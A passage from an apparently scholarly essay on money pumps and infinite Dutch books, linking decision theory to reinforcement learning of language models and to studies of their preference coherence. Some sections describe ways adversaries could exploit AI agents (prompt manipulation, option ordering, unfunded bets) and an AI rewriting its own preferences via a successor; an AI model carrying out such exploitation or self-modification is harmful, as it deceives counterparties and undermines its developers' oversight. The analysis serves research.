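where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With a 1% chance of stopping at each step, this is about $0.99. With a 0.01% chance it is about $0.9999. It approaches a full dollar as q approaches zero, but when q is exactly zero the policy is worth nothing. McGee's bets behave in a similar way. With a 1% chance of stopping before each bet, accepting all of them is worth about 49 cents to Lin.

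The agent's best policy depends on the assumption that it keeps its holding when the offers stop. If it instead loses everything at that point, its best policy is to make five trades and then leave with about 98 cents, because a sixth trade would add less than a cent and carry a 1% risk of losing it all.

An agent with bounded utility can also tolerate some uncertainty about whether the series ends. If Eve thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Satan will never run out of pieces, her expected loss from taking every piece is 0.00001 units, and she would accept that risk to get the apple. Lin, whose utility is unbounded, had to be certain that the ticket seller's funds were limited.

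### Can a rational agent be ruined?

Arntzenius and colleagues first suppose that Eve decides about all the pieces at once. Satan's argument then fails because it assumes that there is a best option. If someone is choosing an outfit from finitely many clothes, and the green trousers go better than any others with every combination, the best outfit must include the green trousers. But Eve has no best set of pieces, since she could improve any finite set by adding another piece. So although taking a given piece is always better than leaving it, rationality doesn't require her to choose a set that includes it, and she should take some very large finite number of pieces.

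If she decides piece by piece, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Otherwise, when Satan offers piece 1,000,001, she will have the same reason to take it as she had for all the others, even if she had announced a plan to stop.

The answer also depends on how she thinks her present choice affects her later ones. If she is sure that her choice about the first piece would lead her to make the same choice about all the others, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her first choice would have no effect on the later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece and so to get herself expelled.

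To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37, for example, can't influence the others, and whatever the others do, Eve is better off if adviser 37 takes piece 37. So no adviser makes a mistake by taking a piece. In their view, agents in circumstances like these are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

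Sometimes a weaker ability, that of forming an intention, is enough. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a man called Fred who must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and who wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two. If he could make success more likely by forming an intention at the start to say "1" every time, it would be irrational not to form it. The intention can guide Fred because he never has a reason to abandon it, unlike Eve, who has a reason to abandon hers at every piece.

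They conclude that infinite Dutch books are not evidence of irrationality, even if finite ones are. The best argument that a Dutch book reveals irrationality, they think, is that someone who judges every bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable. Satan's Apple shows that this principle fails for infinite packages of deals, and they see no reason to expect it to hold for infinite packages of bets.

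Lopez-Wild thinks this goes too far. He would disregard only infinite books, like McGee's, whose expected payoff differs from the limit of the expected payoffs of their finite parts. If the running total always stays within some fixed range, a standard theorem rules out such a difference for an agent whose probabilities are countably additive. Probabilities are countably additive if the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their individual probabilities.

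One puzzle in Arntzenius and colleagues' paper involves an agent without such probabilities. God is about to choose one of infinitely many planets. The archangel Gabriel thinks they are all equally likely, so he gives each an infinitesimal probability. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. On planet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses it and receives 1/2^n dollars if not. Each bet looks excellent to Gabriel. If he takes them all, however, he is sure to lose one, and his winnings on the rest come to less than $1, so he loses more than $1 overall.

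The running total in this case never goes below −$2 or above $1, so bounded utility doesn't prevent Gabriel's loss. Lopez-Wild argues that such a loss does reveal irrationality, because an agent with countably additive probabilities would avoid it. But after any finite number of bets, Gabriel is almost certain to be ahead, so this book also depends on an endless series of bets.

### Meacham's objection to binding as an excuse

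Meacham attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues what he calls the Binding Principle, which is that a decision theory's bad results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects it because the power to bind herself would give Eve extra options and so put her in a different situation. Her doing well there wouldn't excuse a theory that leads to her ruin when she can't bind herself. Knowing everything would also help her, but nobody thinks we can disregard a decision theory's bad results for agents who don't know everything.

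He grants that the excuse would work if no decision theory could save an agent that can't bind itself. But he thinks that some can. His example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. It scores a complete strategy S, covering every choice the agent might ever face, by

Σ p₀(w, given S) × u₀(w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might turn out, and p₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent then acts as the best strategy says. Unlike resolute choice, this doesn't require the agent to have made a plan beforehand or to have any special willpower.

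As Meacham notes, this rule no longer requires Eve to ruin herself, but it still permits her to. She has no best strategy, so Meacham allows her any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit. Stopping after 100 pieces qualifies, but so does stopping after 101 or 102, so the rule permits her to take one more piece every time. Rules that make an earlier plan binding do forbid her to ruin herself, if she has made such a plan.

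Cohesive decision theory has problems in other cases too. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she expects to drink. Meacham admits that this is counterintuitive and says that the standard theory may still be the best one overall, despite the problem that Satan's Apple poses for it.

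### Do money pumps prove too much?

Eve wants to stay in the Garden and would like some apple. These preferences seem reasonable, satisfy all four axioms, and can be represented by a bounded utility function. If they can lead to a sure loss, it seems that being open to a sure loss can't show that preferences are irrational.

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) call the problem a "discontinuity at infinity", because a series of better and better plans converges on a plan that is much worse. They consider several solutions, including binding and models in which agents revise their expectations about their own choices as they deliberate. They conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid if all of these solutions fail.

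Gustafsson replies that no series of this kind can require an agent to accept every offer. Suppose the Infinite Money Pump did. At the first offer, the agent would foresee accepting all the later ones. It would then end up a dollar poorer if it accepted now and keep what it has if it refused, so it should refuse, which contradicts the assumption. He argues that accepting every offer isn't even permissible under a more cautious form of backward induction, which avoids options that could rationally lead to something worse than the alternative could.

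Gustafsson presents this proof as an answer to Arntzenius and colleagues, since it assumes neither that the agent can bind itself nor that it can influence its later choices. But in his pump, a single refusal ends the series, so the agent can always keep what it has, whereas Satan keeps offering Eve pieces after she refuses one. Suppose that rationality requires Eve to take every piece. When offered the first, she foresees that she will take all the others whatever she does now. She will therefore have to leave the Garden either way, so she should take the first piece for the extra apple. This leads to no contradiction, so his proof doesn't help her.

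Eve's situation also becomes a money pump if God offers to send Satan away for 5 units. She expects to end up at −9 if Satan stays, so she would pay. But she could have kept those 5 units, and her place in the Garden, by refusing God's offer and every piece of the apple.

A defender of money-pump arguments can answer the objection by restricting them to finite series. The restriction is more than a convenience, because obeying the axioms protects an agent from every finite pump but doesn't prevent a loss in an endless series, where there may be no best plan to follow.

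Even in Gustafsson's own pump, backward induction gives the agent very little guidance, because no prediction of which offers the agent would refuse if it reached them is consistent with backward induction at every offer. At any offer, the agent should accept if it would refuse some later one, since it would then leave with more money, and it should refuse if it would accept all the later ones. So if there is some offer it would refuse, it must accept all the later ones. But at the very next offer it would still accept everything afterwards, so it should refuse that one, which is a contradiction. If there is no offer it would refuse, it should refuse the first, which is also a contradiction.

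Gustafsson only sketches what the agent should do instead, which is to leave with what it had at the start. Any reason for accepting more offers would lead the agent either to never stop or to stop at an arbitrary number, and when it reached that number it would no longer find the reason convincing. If the exploiter first offers to go away for a small fee, the agent should likewise decline to pay and then decline the first dollar.

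An agent that does this has turned down free money. Gustafsson accepts that this is unavoidable, since any agent that stops could have stopped later with more. He concludes that money-pump arguments should treat only exploitation, not the loss of a sure benefit, as a sign of irrationality. Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, rejects a distinction of this kind. Bales argues that if it is irrational for agents to knowingly make themselves worse off than they could have been, it shouldn't matter whether they also end up worse off than they started, and that people are known to give the status quo too much weight. By that standard, though, every response to an endless series of improving offers is irrational, so the standard can't show that one agent's preferences are worse than another's.

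### Small chances of choosing differently

An agent can avoid the loss in the Infinite Money Pump by randomizing. If it has a 1% chance of refusing each offer, it will eventually refuse one with probability 1, and it will leave with $99 on average. With a 0.1% chance, it will leave with $999 on average. Any fixed chance above zero prevents the loss, but a smaller chance earns more on average, so there is no best one. Gustafsson recommends the lowest chance that stands out to the agent, but he warns that when the random outcome is to refuse, the agent would prefer to randomize again.

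In Satan's Apple, a small amount of randomness has the opposite effect. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every piece, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each piece by mistake. Because the offers never end, she takes infinitely many pieces with probability 1. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to Jamie Dreier. Even binding herself therefore saves Eve only if the binding is extremely reliable.

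The agent in Gustafsson's pump can avoid the loss by refusing once, but Eve has to stop taking pieces at some point and never take another, so her chance of a mistake would have to shrink as the offers went on. If it halved with each piece, for example, she would make only finitely many mistakes, with probability 1. Her chance of a mistake wouldn't have to shrink if the number of pieces were finite. If Satan stopped after a billion, she would take about 100 by mistake and stay in the Garden.

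## Which exploitable situations training can punish

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a numerical score called a reward. The training algorithm then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Each attempt is called an episode. Training can therefore penalise an exploitable habit only if the habit lowers the reward in episodes that take place. No episode contains infinitely many pieces of apple, so training cannot penalise a habit for losses that would arise only in that case.

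### How a reward changes behaviour

Developers of language models often use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses a common reward for questions with checkable answers, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *LEEPS* (2026) describes another restraint, called clipping. Once an update has changed the probability of a word by more than a set fraction, changing it further no longer improves the training objective, so one exceptional result can't drastically change the model.

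Training episodes also have to end. In one training run reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each answer was limited to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). The model gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, which makes 512 episodes, so 10 million episodes would take about 19,500 steps.

Many other reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards. If the discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1, the system's total score is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. When no single reward exceeds R, the total can't exceed R/(1 − γ). With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100 even for an episode that never ends, and all the rewards after the first thousand steps add less than 0.005. Discounting is less necessary for language models trained on checkable questions because, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) explains, the whole answer gets a single reward.

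An agent's utility may be unlimited even if the reward it is trained on is limited. *Math for AI safety* warns that an agent often doesn't adopt its training reward as its own goal, especially once its surroundings differ from those in training.

### The sampling limit

If a situation arises with probability q in each episode, the expected number of times it arises in n episodes is qn. The probability that it never arises is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. For 10 million episodes, this gives:

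| Frequency of the situation | Expected number of occurrences | Chance that it occurs at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

For training to punish an exploitable situation, the system must encounter it and respond to it in more than one way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that if every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports the same problem for agents that use software tools. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several algorithms besides GRPO also learn nothing from a task on which every attempt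 fails.

*Goldilocks RL* gives the chance of such a wasted group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that each of the G attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent pays the dean in the Upfront Money Pump 999 times out of 1,000, and gets a reward of 1 for refusing all three offers and 0 otherwise. A group of 16 attempts then has a 98.4% chance of containing no refusal. If the pump appears in one episode in 100,000, the agent meets it about 100 times in 10 million episodes, and the expected number of refusals is 0.1.

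This happens in practice with difficult questions. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on 64,000 prompts with eight attempts at a time, during which the model went for long stretches without answering many of them correctly even once.

Developers who know about a pump can get around both problems by putting it into training as often as they like and showing the model examples of refusing. This works only if the deal fits into an episode.

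### The finite pumps in training

The figures below for particular pumps are calculated from the pumps' definitions, not taken from experiments or the literature. They assume that the reward is the agent's payoff in dollars unless stated otherwise.

The Upfront Money Pump involves no chance, so an attempt in which the agent pays the dean always ends with $20 less than one in which it refuses all three offers. A single comparison is therefore enough to reveal the loss.

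An equally certain loss can be hard to detect when payoffs are random, as with the $100 fee in the coin-toss pump for Independence. The $5 million prize comes up 45% of the time, so payoffs have a standard deviation of about $2.5 million. Because a learner follows only one course of action in each episode, it would need about 5 billion episodes of each to detect a $100 difference with reasonable confidence.

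The learner is likely to lose the habit anyway, because swapping lowers its average reward. After heads, keeping the 90% chance of $5 million pays $4.5 million on average, whereas swapping it pays $1 million. The learner can discover this within a few dozen episodes, and once it no longer wants to swap, it has no reason to pay for protection against swapping. The pressure to change comes almost entirely from this difference in average reward rather than from the sure loss.

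Some training pushes towards exploitable preferences. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train models on conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over some worst fraction of the results, because rare harmful answers can do serious damage. Suppose an agent ranks gambles by the average of the worst half of their results. It prefers a 75% chance of $300 to a certain $100, since the worst half of the gamble averages $150. Now put a coin toss first, with $50 on tails and the original choice on heads:

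| Choice on heads | Average of the worst half, without a coin toss | Average of the worst half, with the toss first |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for certain | $100 | $50 |
| 75% chance of $300 | $150 | $37.50 |

The preference reverses, and Gustafsson's pump for Independence exploits this kind of reversal. The developers may have good reasons for choosing this training target, but it doesn't move the agent towards expected utility theory.

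### Where sampling pushes against expected utility

An agent that refuses to pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death in each of 10 million episodes has a 99% chance of never dying, in which case its training data show only the pennies it saved. If death is as bad as losing $10 billion, removing the risk is worth $10 and the agent should pay. Training will nevertheless teach it to refuse, and would do the same if death were infinitely bad. If the risk were one in a thousand, an agent that refused would die about 10,000 times and would learn to pay. So training on samples teaches the candy-bar lover to ignore sufficiently small risks, but it also teaches this to an agent that had been weighing them correctly.

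The St Petersburg gamble has an infinite expected payoff, but the average of n plays typically grows only like log₂ n, because n plays are likely to include each prize size up to about n dollars, and each size adds about a dollar to the average. The average is typically about $20 after a million plays and about $30 after a billion. In about one in 500 runs of a million plays, though, a single prize of a billion dollars or more lifts the average above $1,000. The average would typically take about 2^100 plays, or 10^30, to reach $100.

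A learner offered tickets at $100 each will therefore learn to refuse them, although Lin would pay any finite price. It can't distinguish an endless game from one that stops after 40 tosses, since the chance that at least one of a million plays lasts longer than 40 tosses is only about one in a million. The endless game is also impossible to build. Computers' standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers can't represent 2^1,024, so rewards stored in it can cover a game of at most 1,023 tosses.

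This experience would protect Lin from the stranger's money pump by making her underestimate the gamble. She pays $50 to avoid the meeting because she foresees that she would otherwise give up her ticket and $100 for a fresh one. A learner whose fresh tickets have averaged $20 sees that swap as a bad deal, so it meets the stranger, usually keeps its ticket and saves the fee.

With McGee's bets, different learners draw opposite lessons. The average gain of 50 cents from the first 20 bets depends on a win of about $3.1 million that comes up once in about two million plays. In a million plays, the results are:

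| Number of wins | Chance | Average result per play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | −$1.00 |
| One | 30% | +$2.15 |
| Two or more | 8% | +$5.29 or more |

Most learners offered twenty bets would conclude that the bets are bad and learn to refuse them, and the rest would think them much better than they are. A learner offered only the first ten would see about 490 wins in a million plays, estimate the 50-cent gain to within about 7 cents, and learn to take the bets.

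Because GRPO rescales rewards, it keeps pushing the learner towards refusing the 20 bets, no matter how many episodes it has. In a group of G attempts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), however large the reward. For 16 attempts this limit is about 3.9, so a win of $3 million can count for no more than a win of $3. Suppose eight attempts accept the 20 bets and eight refuse. In nearly every group, all eight acceptances lose a dollar, and each gets an advantage of −1. A win comes up only once in two million times and then counts for at most 3.9, which isn't enough to outweigh these losses. An algorithm that subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation would correctly push the learner towards accepting, given enough episodes.

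Endless series of offers are a different case, because Eve's habit of accepting every offer ruins her in an endless series but is rewarded in finite versions. Training would strengthen that habit and would never include an endless series to correct it. Discounting can limit the damage in Yudkowsky's series. A discount factor of 0.99 per day has the same effect as a 1% risk of losing everything at each trade, so the agent does best to stop after five trades, even if the offers would continue forever.

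### Adversaries and self-modification

Adversaries can make a rare situation common. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly narrows its search to the prompts that produce the worst responses. In ten open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run), successive rounds found increasingly severe behaviour. If each round kept the worst tenth of the responses, nine rounds would reach behaviour that naturally occurs once in a billion responses. With a thousand prompts per round, this would take 9,000 prompts rather than a billion. The behaviours in the study, such as producing far too much text, weren't money pumps, but the same kind of search could look for trades that a model accepts even though they leave it worse off.

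An adversary can carry out any finite pump with ordinary goods and a little time. They can't fund a St Petersburg gamble or make an endless series of offers, but they might pretend they can. A seller with no savings could offer McGee's first 20 bets to a million trading agents, collect a dollar from nearly all of them and have a 62% chance of never owing a payout. The agents' mistake would be to believe that the seller could pay. Training could correct it by teaching them to check, without changing their preferences.

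In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described a wider pressure that arises when a self-modifying system searches itself for weaknesses. In the paper behind that talk, Omohundro (2008) predicted that such systems would also represent their goals as explicit utility functions. Which weaknesses a system can find depends on how it searches. If it runs altered versions of itself through simulated deals, it faces the same sampling limit as its developers. It can examine an infinite gamble only by reasoning about it.

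### Generalisation from small cases to large ones

A trained system may apply what it learned to cases far outside its training. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then tested it on gambles with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model chose between a safe option, representing cooperation with humans, and a riskier option with a far larger prize, representing rebellion. The untrained model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. After training, the rate was between 39% and about 70%, depending on the method. The researchers think this is still too unreliable for a safety measure.

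The target in these experiments was a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion,

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is the agent's wealth in dollars. Such an agent prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, taught it by describing a character instead of giving sample choices between gambles. They wrote a list of statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the formula, and trained models to behave as though they always had the list in front of them. The training tasks were open-ended decisions and left out menus of gambles with numerical odds.

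The models still became more cautious when choosing from such menus. On tests that changed the format, for instance by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on sample choices. But on two Gemma models, training on sample choices worked at least as well, and one Gemma model became too cautious.

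This is one way finite training could affect infinite cases. The formula applies to every amount of money, so an agent that had really learned it would also have preferences about gambles it had never seen. It would value a St Petersburg ticket at about $7, and the stranger couldn't exploit it the way they exploited Lin.

But the function is bounded only above. Suppose the agent must pay $70 for each toss of a coin until it lands heads. The average cost is $140, but each further toss slightly more than doubles the agent's disutility while halving the probability, so the expected utility is minus infinity. If the agent can go into unlimited debt, it would pay any finite sum to escape this gamble, and Lin's trades work against it with losses in place of prizes. At $69 a toss, it would pay no more than about $576 to escape, and no test on ordinary gambles would reveal the jump between the two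 cases.

It is also hard to know which rule a system has learned. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, while two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. Two of the frontier models gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. No experiment at a single scale could have predicted this increase. Training for other goals can also change attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse, without anyone having to exploit them.

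### Reflection on the arguments

Reasoning can make up for missing experience. Anyone who knows the odds can work out that McGee's first 20 bets are worth 50 cents without seeing a win. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how models make risky choices when they are told the odds and when they see only a record of past results. Conversational models behaved very differently in the two conditions, but reasoning models behaved much the same in both. Reasoning can also handle infinite cases, because a proof about infinitely many bets takes only a few lines.

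It is less clear that the proof would change the agent's preferences. Suppose Lin could rewrite herself to have the bounded utility function x/(x + 1,000,000). This would save her the $50 fee, but her new self would sell a St Petersburg ticket for $20, far too little by her present standards. She would do better to keep her preferences and plan to meet the stranger without giving up her ticket. Bales makes a similar point about circular preferences. If an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it might build a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor would pay to swap C for A, even though its maker prefers C.

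An agent would have to take the argument as evidence that it had been valuing the wrong things. A language model might do so because it has learned from human writing about rationality. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in a model's training text influences how the model behaves. But Russell and Isaacs offer an argument for limiting utility, while Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne deny that infinite Dutch books reveal any irrationality, so learning from this literature wouldn't change every model's preferences in the same way.

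Some preferences give a reflective agent little reason to change them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues that constant absolute risk aversion is stable in this way. It satisfies the four axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work against it. It also withstands the argument that a cautious agent should take a favourable gamble if it can repeat it often enough, because an agent with this kind of risk aversion values a set of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values. A 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38 to it, so ten such tickets are worth about $380, and it still prefers ten guaranteed payments of $40. However, the stability argument covers only finite pumps, and an agent that knew about the $70 coin game would know of a weakness that Thornley and MacAskill don't discuss.

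### Why full immunity may not be worth the cost

Bales argues that an agent loses nothing to a merely hypothetical money pump. It suffers a real loss only if other people know its preferences, want to exploit them and have the means to do so. If an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Immunity to money pumps also gives less protection than it seems to, because even a perfect expected utility maximiser can lose to fraudsters who give it false information or to skilled investors who know more than it does.

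His evidence from existing institutions is suggestive. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face intense competition, yet voting has survived, perhaps partly because such cycles are uncommon. If three members rank three plans at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Boards also have agendas and seldom reopen a decision whenever someone proposes an alternative, so they can avoid a loss without transitive preferences.

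The comparison with companies is weaker for an AI model with many identical copies. Someone who finds a cycle in one board's votes can exploit only that company, but a trade that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them. Immunity to simple, repeatable pumps is therefore more valuable for AI systems than Bales's examples suggest.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers might save a system more money by spending the same effort on making it better at finance. Exact expected utility maximisation is also computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. A coarser description makes the calculation manageable, but then the agent ignores differences that might matter. Bales adds that greater intelligence may make consistency harder, because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

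He therefore expects pressure towards approximate coherence, strongest in situations that a system meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This prediction is easier to reconcile with current systems, since Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large, persistent inconsistencies in six language models. It also fits the sampling limit, because a system has the most chances to learn from a loss in the situations that arise most often in training.

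## What tests of language models have found

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have preferences of their own, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. They compiled 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders, combined the answers and fitted a utility function to them.

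In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three options formed a circle like the professor's, compared with about a quarter if a model answered at random. In larger models, the utility fitted to a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

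A rate below 1% can still leave many circles. Five hundred options make 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 circles, and an exploiter needs only one. But many of them might disappear if the model were asked again, because a model that is nearly indifferent between options may not choose the same one each time.

### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that it's easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They wanted to know whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it doesn't, but does prefer the improved A to the original, its preferences form a circle.

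They took 100 descriptions from *Utility Engineering* and used seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, which took about 420,000 queries. Each description and comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and a curve passes if it never falls as the description improves. The pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, were:

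| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size did better when they could reason before answering. The largest model did worse than the middle-sized one, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale.

However, the test is strict, because a single different answer among the 140 behind each curve can make that curve fail. If falls at each of the six steps were independent, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean a fall at about one step in twelve, and 74.3% would mean about one in twenty. Another model, GPT-5.5, also checked that each version was better than the last, so a model with consistent but unusual values could fail. These results are therefore compatible with the low rate of circles in *Utility Engineering*, since a model whose choices are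 mostly consistent will still show some inconsistencies if someone tests enough of them.

### Tests of the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. It scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied these axioms. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

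Qwen3-4B, a small model, was then tested more closely with reasoning switched on. When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, it almost always took whichever had the higher expected payoff. But it strongly preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. This preference is the pattern in the Ellsberg paradox, and a finite pump can exploit it.

The model's attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled. An exploiter who could write part of its prompt might sell it a gamble for the full expected payoff, then tell it to act afraid and buy the gamble back for less. This would take only two trades, but it would work only if the model didn't anticipate the second.

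Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models menus of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. The models' choices were transitive, or very nearly so, and the models avoided investments that were worse on both measures. However, irrelevant changes to the menu could affect their preferences. Moving an investment to a different position could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two. These effects changed a model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

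Neither of these results is much evidence about Completeness in Gustafsson's sense. Buchanan and Foster measured how reliably a model answered with one of the labels on the menu, and *Utility Engineering* measured how decisively a model chose. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one even if it has a preferential gap between the two options. The curves in *Incoherent Values?* come closer to testing for a gap, because they show how a model responds when an option improves, but a curve that stays at 50% counts as a pass. Such a curve could come from a preferential gap or from a model that always picks the first option, since each option comes first half the time.

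### The order of the options

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, such as disloyalty and offences against sanctity. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total.

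In 36 of the 60 sets, the options that the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking of the seven categories. If coin tosses had decided which option was favoured, only about one set in 400 would have done so. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked option at least 90% of the time in every pair. In another test, 13 sets were consistent with a model switching between several transitive rankings.

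Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons, either by producing a different ranking or by changing which choices broke Transitivity. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking. Those average rankings matched none of the individual sets. *Utility Engineering* also averaged over both orders, so averaging may have produced some of the coherence it found. However, Wasson and colleagues tested models without reasoning, using the probabilities the models gave to the first word of an answer, and reasoning might have made the rankings steadier.

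The order of options matters for exploitation because the exploiter chooses that order. Suppose a model has an apple, is nearly indifferent between an apple and an orange, and leans towards whichever comes first. An exploiter could offer it "an orange for a penny, or keep your apple", and then "an apple for a penny, or keep your orange". If the model accepts both trades, it has paid two pennies to end up with an apple again.

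Order also affects models that act instead of answering questions. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop in a simulated online store, in more than 80,000 trials. The models chose between two products while the researchers varied the products' order, prices, ratings and labels such as "best seller". The order in which people saw the products changed their choices by 4 percentage points, and the labels changed them by about 10. For the models, the largest effects of order, price, ratings and labels were more than 90 points. A strong response to price or ratings can be sensible, but a response to order is harder to defend. Each trial ended once the model put something in its basket, so the researchers could not offer it a second trade.

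### Dutch books against models' forecasts

Researchers have measured possible losses more directly for probabilities than for preferences. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that a later return would fall within a given range. They used 100 combinations of stock and date, asked about many overlapping ranges, and collected 365,100 answers. They then calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting at the model's stated probabilities:

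maximum over stakes b of [ minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here bᵢ is the stake on event i, which is negative for a bet against it, and pᵢ is the model's probability for that event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The limit on total stakes is necessary because anyone with a sure profit could otherwise double it by doubling the bets. For that reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also searches for Dutch books against language models, records only whether one exists.

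In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it and 0.8167 to the two combined. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so an exploiter could buy a $1 bet on each range for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, and the exploiter keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

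The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of this model's answers were identical when the researchers asked the same question five times.

Andrews and Sarkar asked each of these questions in a separate session. When they put all 14 questions about the next day's return into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero. This suggests that the exploiter's advantage depends on the model lacking information about the other questions. Gustafsson's definition of a money pump rules out such an advantage.

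The profits are also hypothetical. The researchers calculated the bets afterwards and never offered them to the models, which might have refused to bet at their own stated probabilities.

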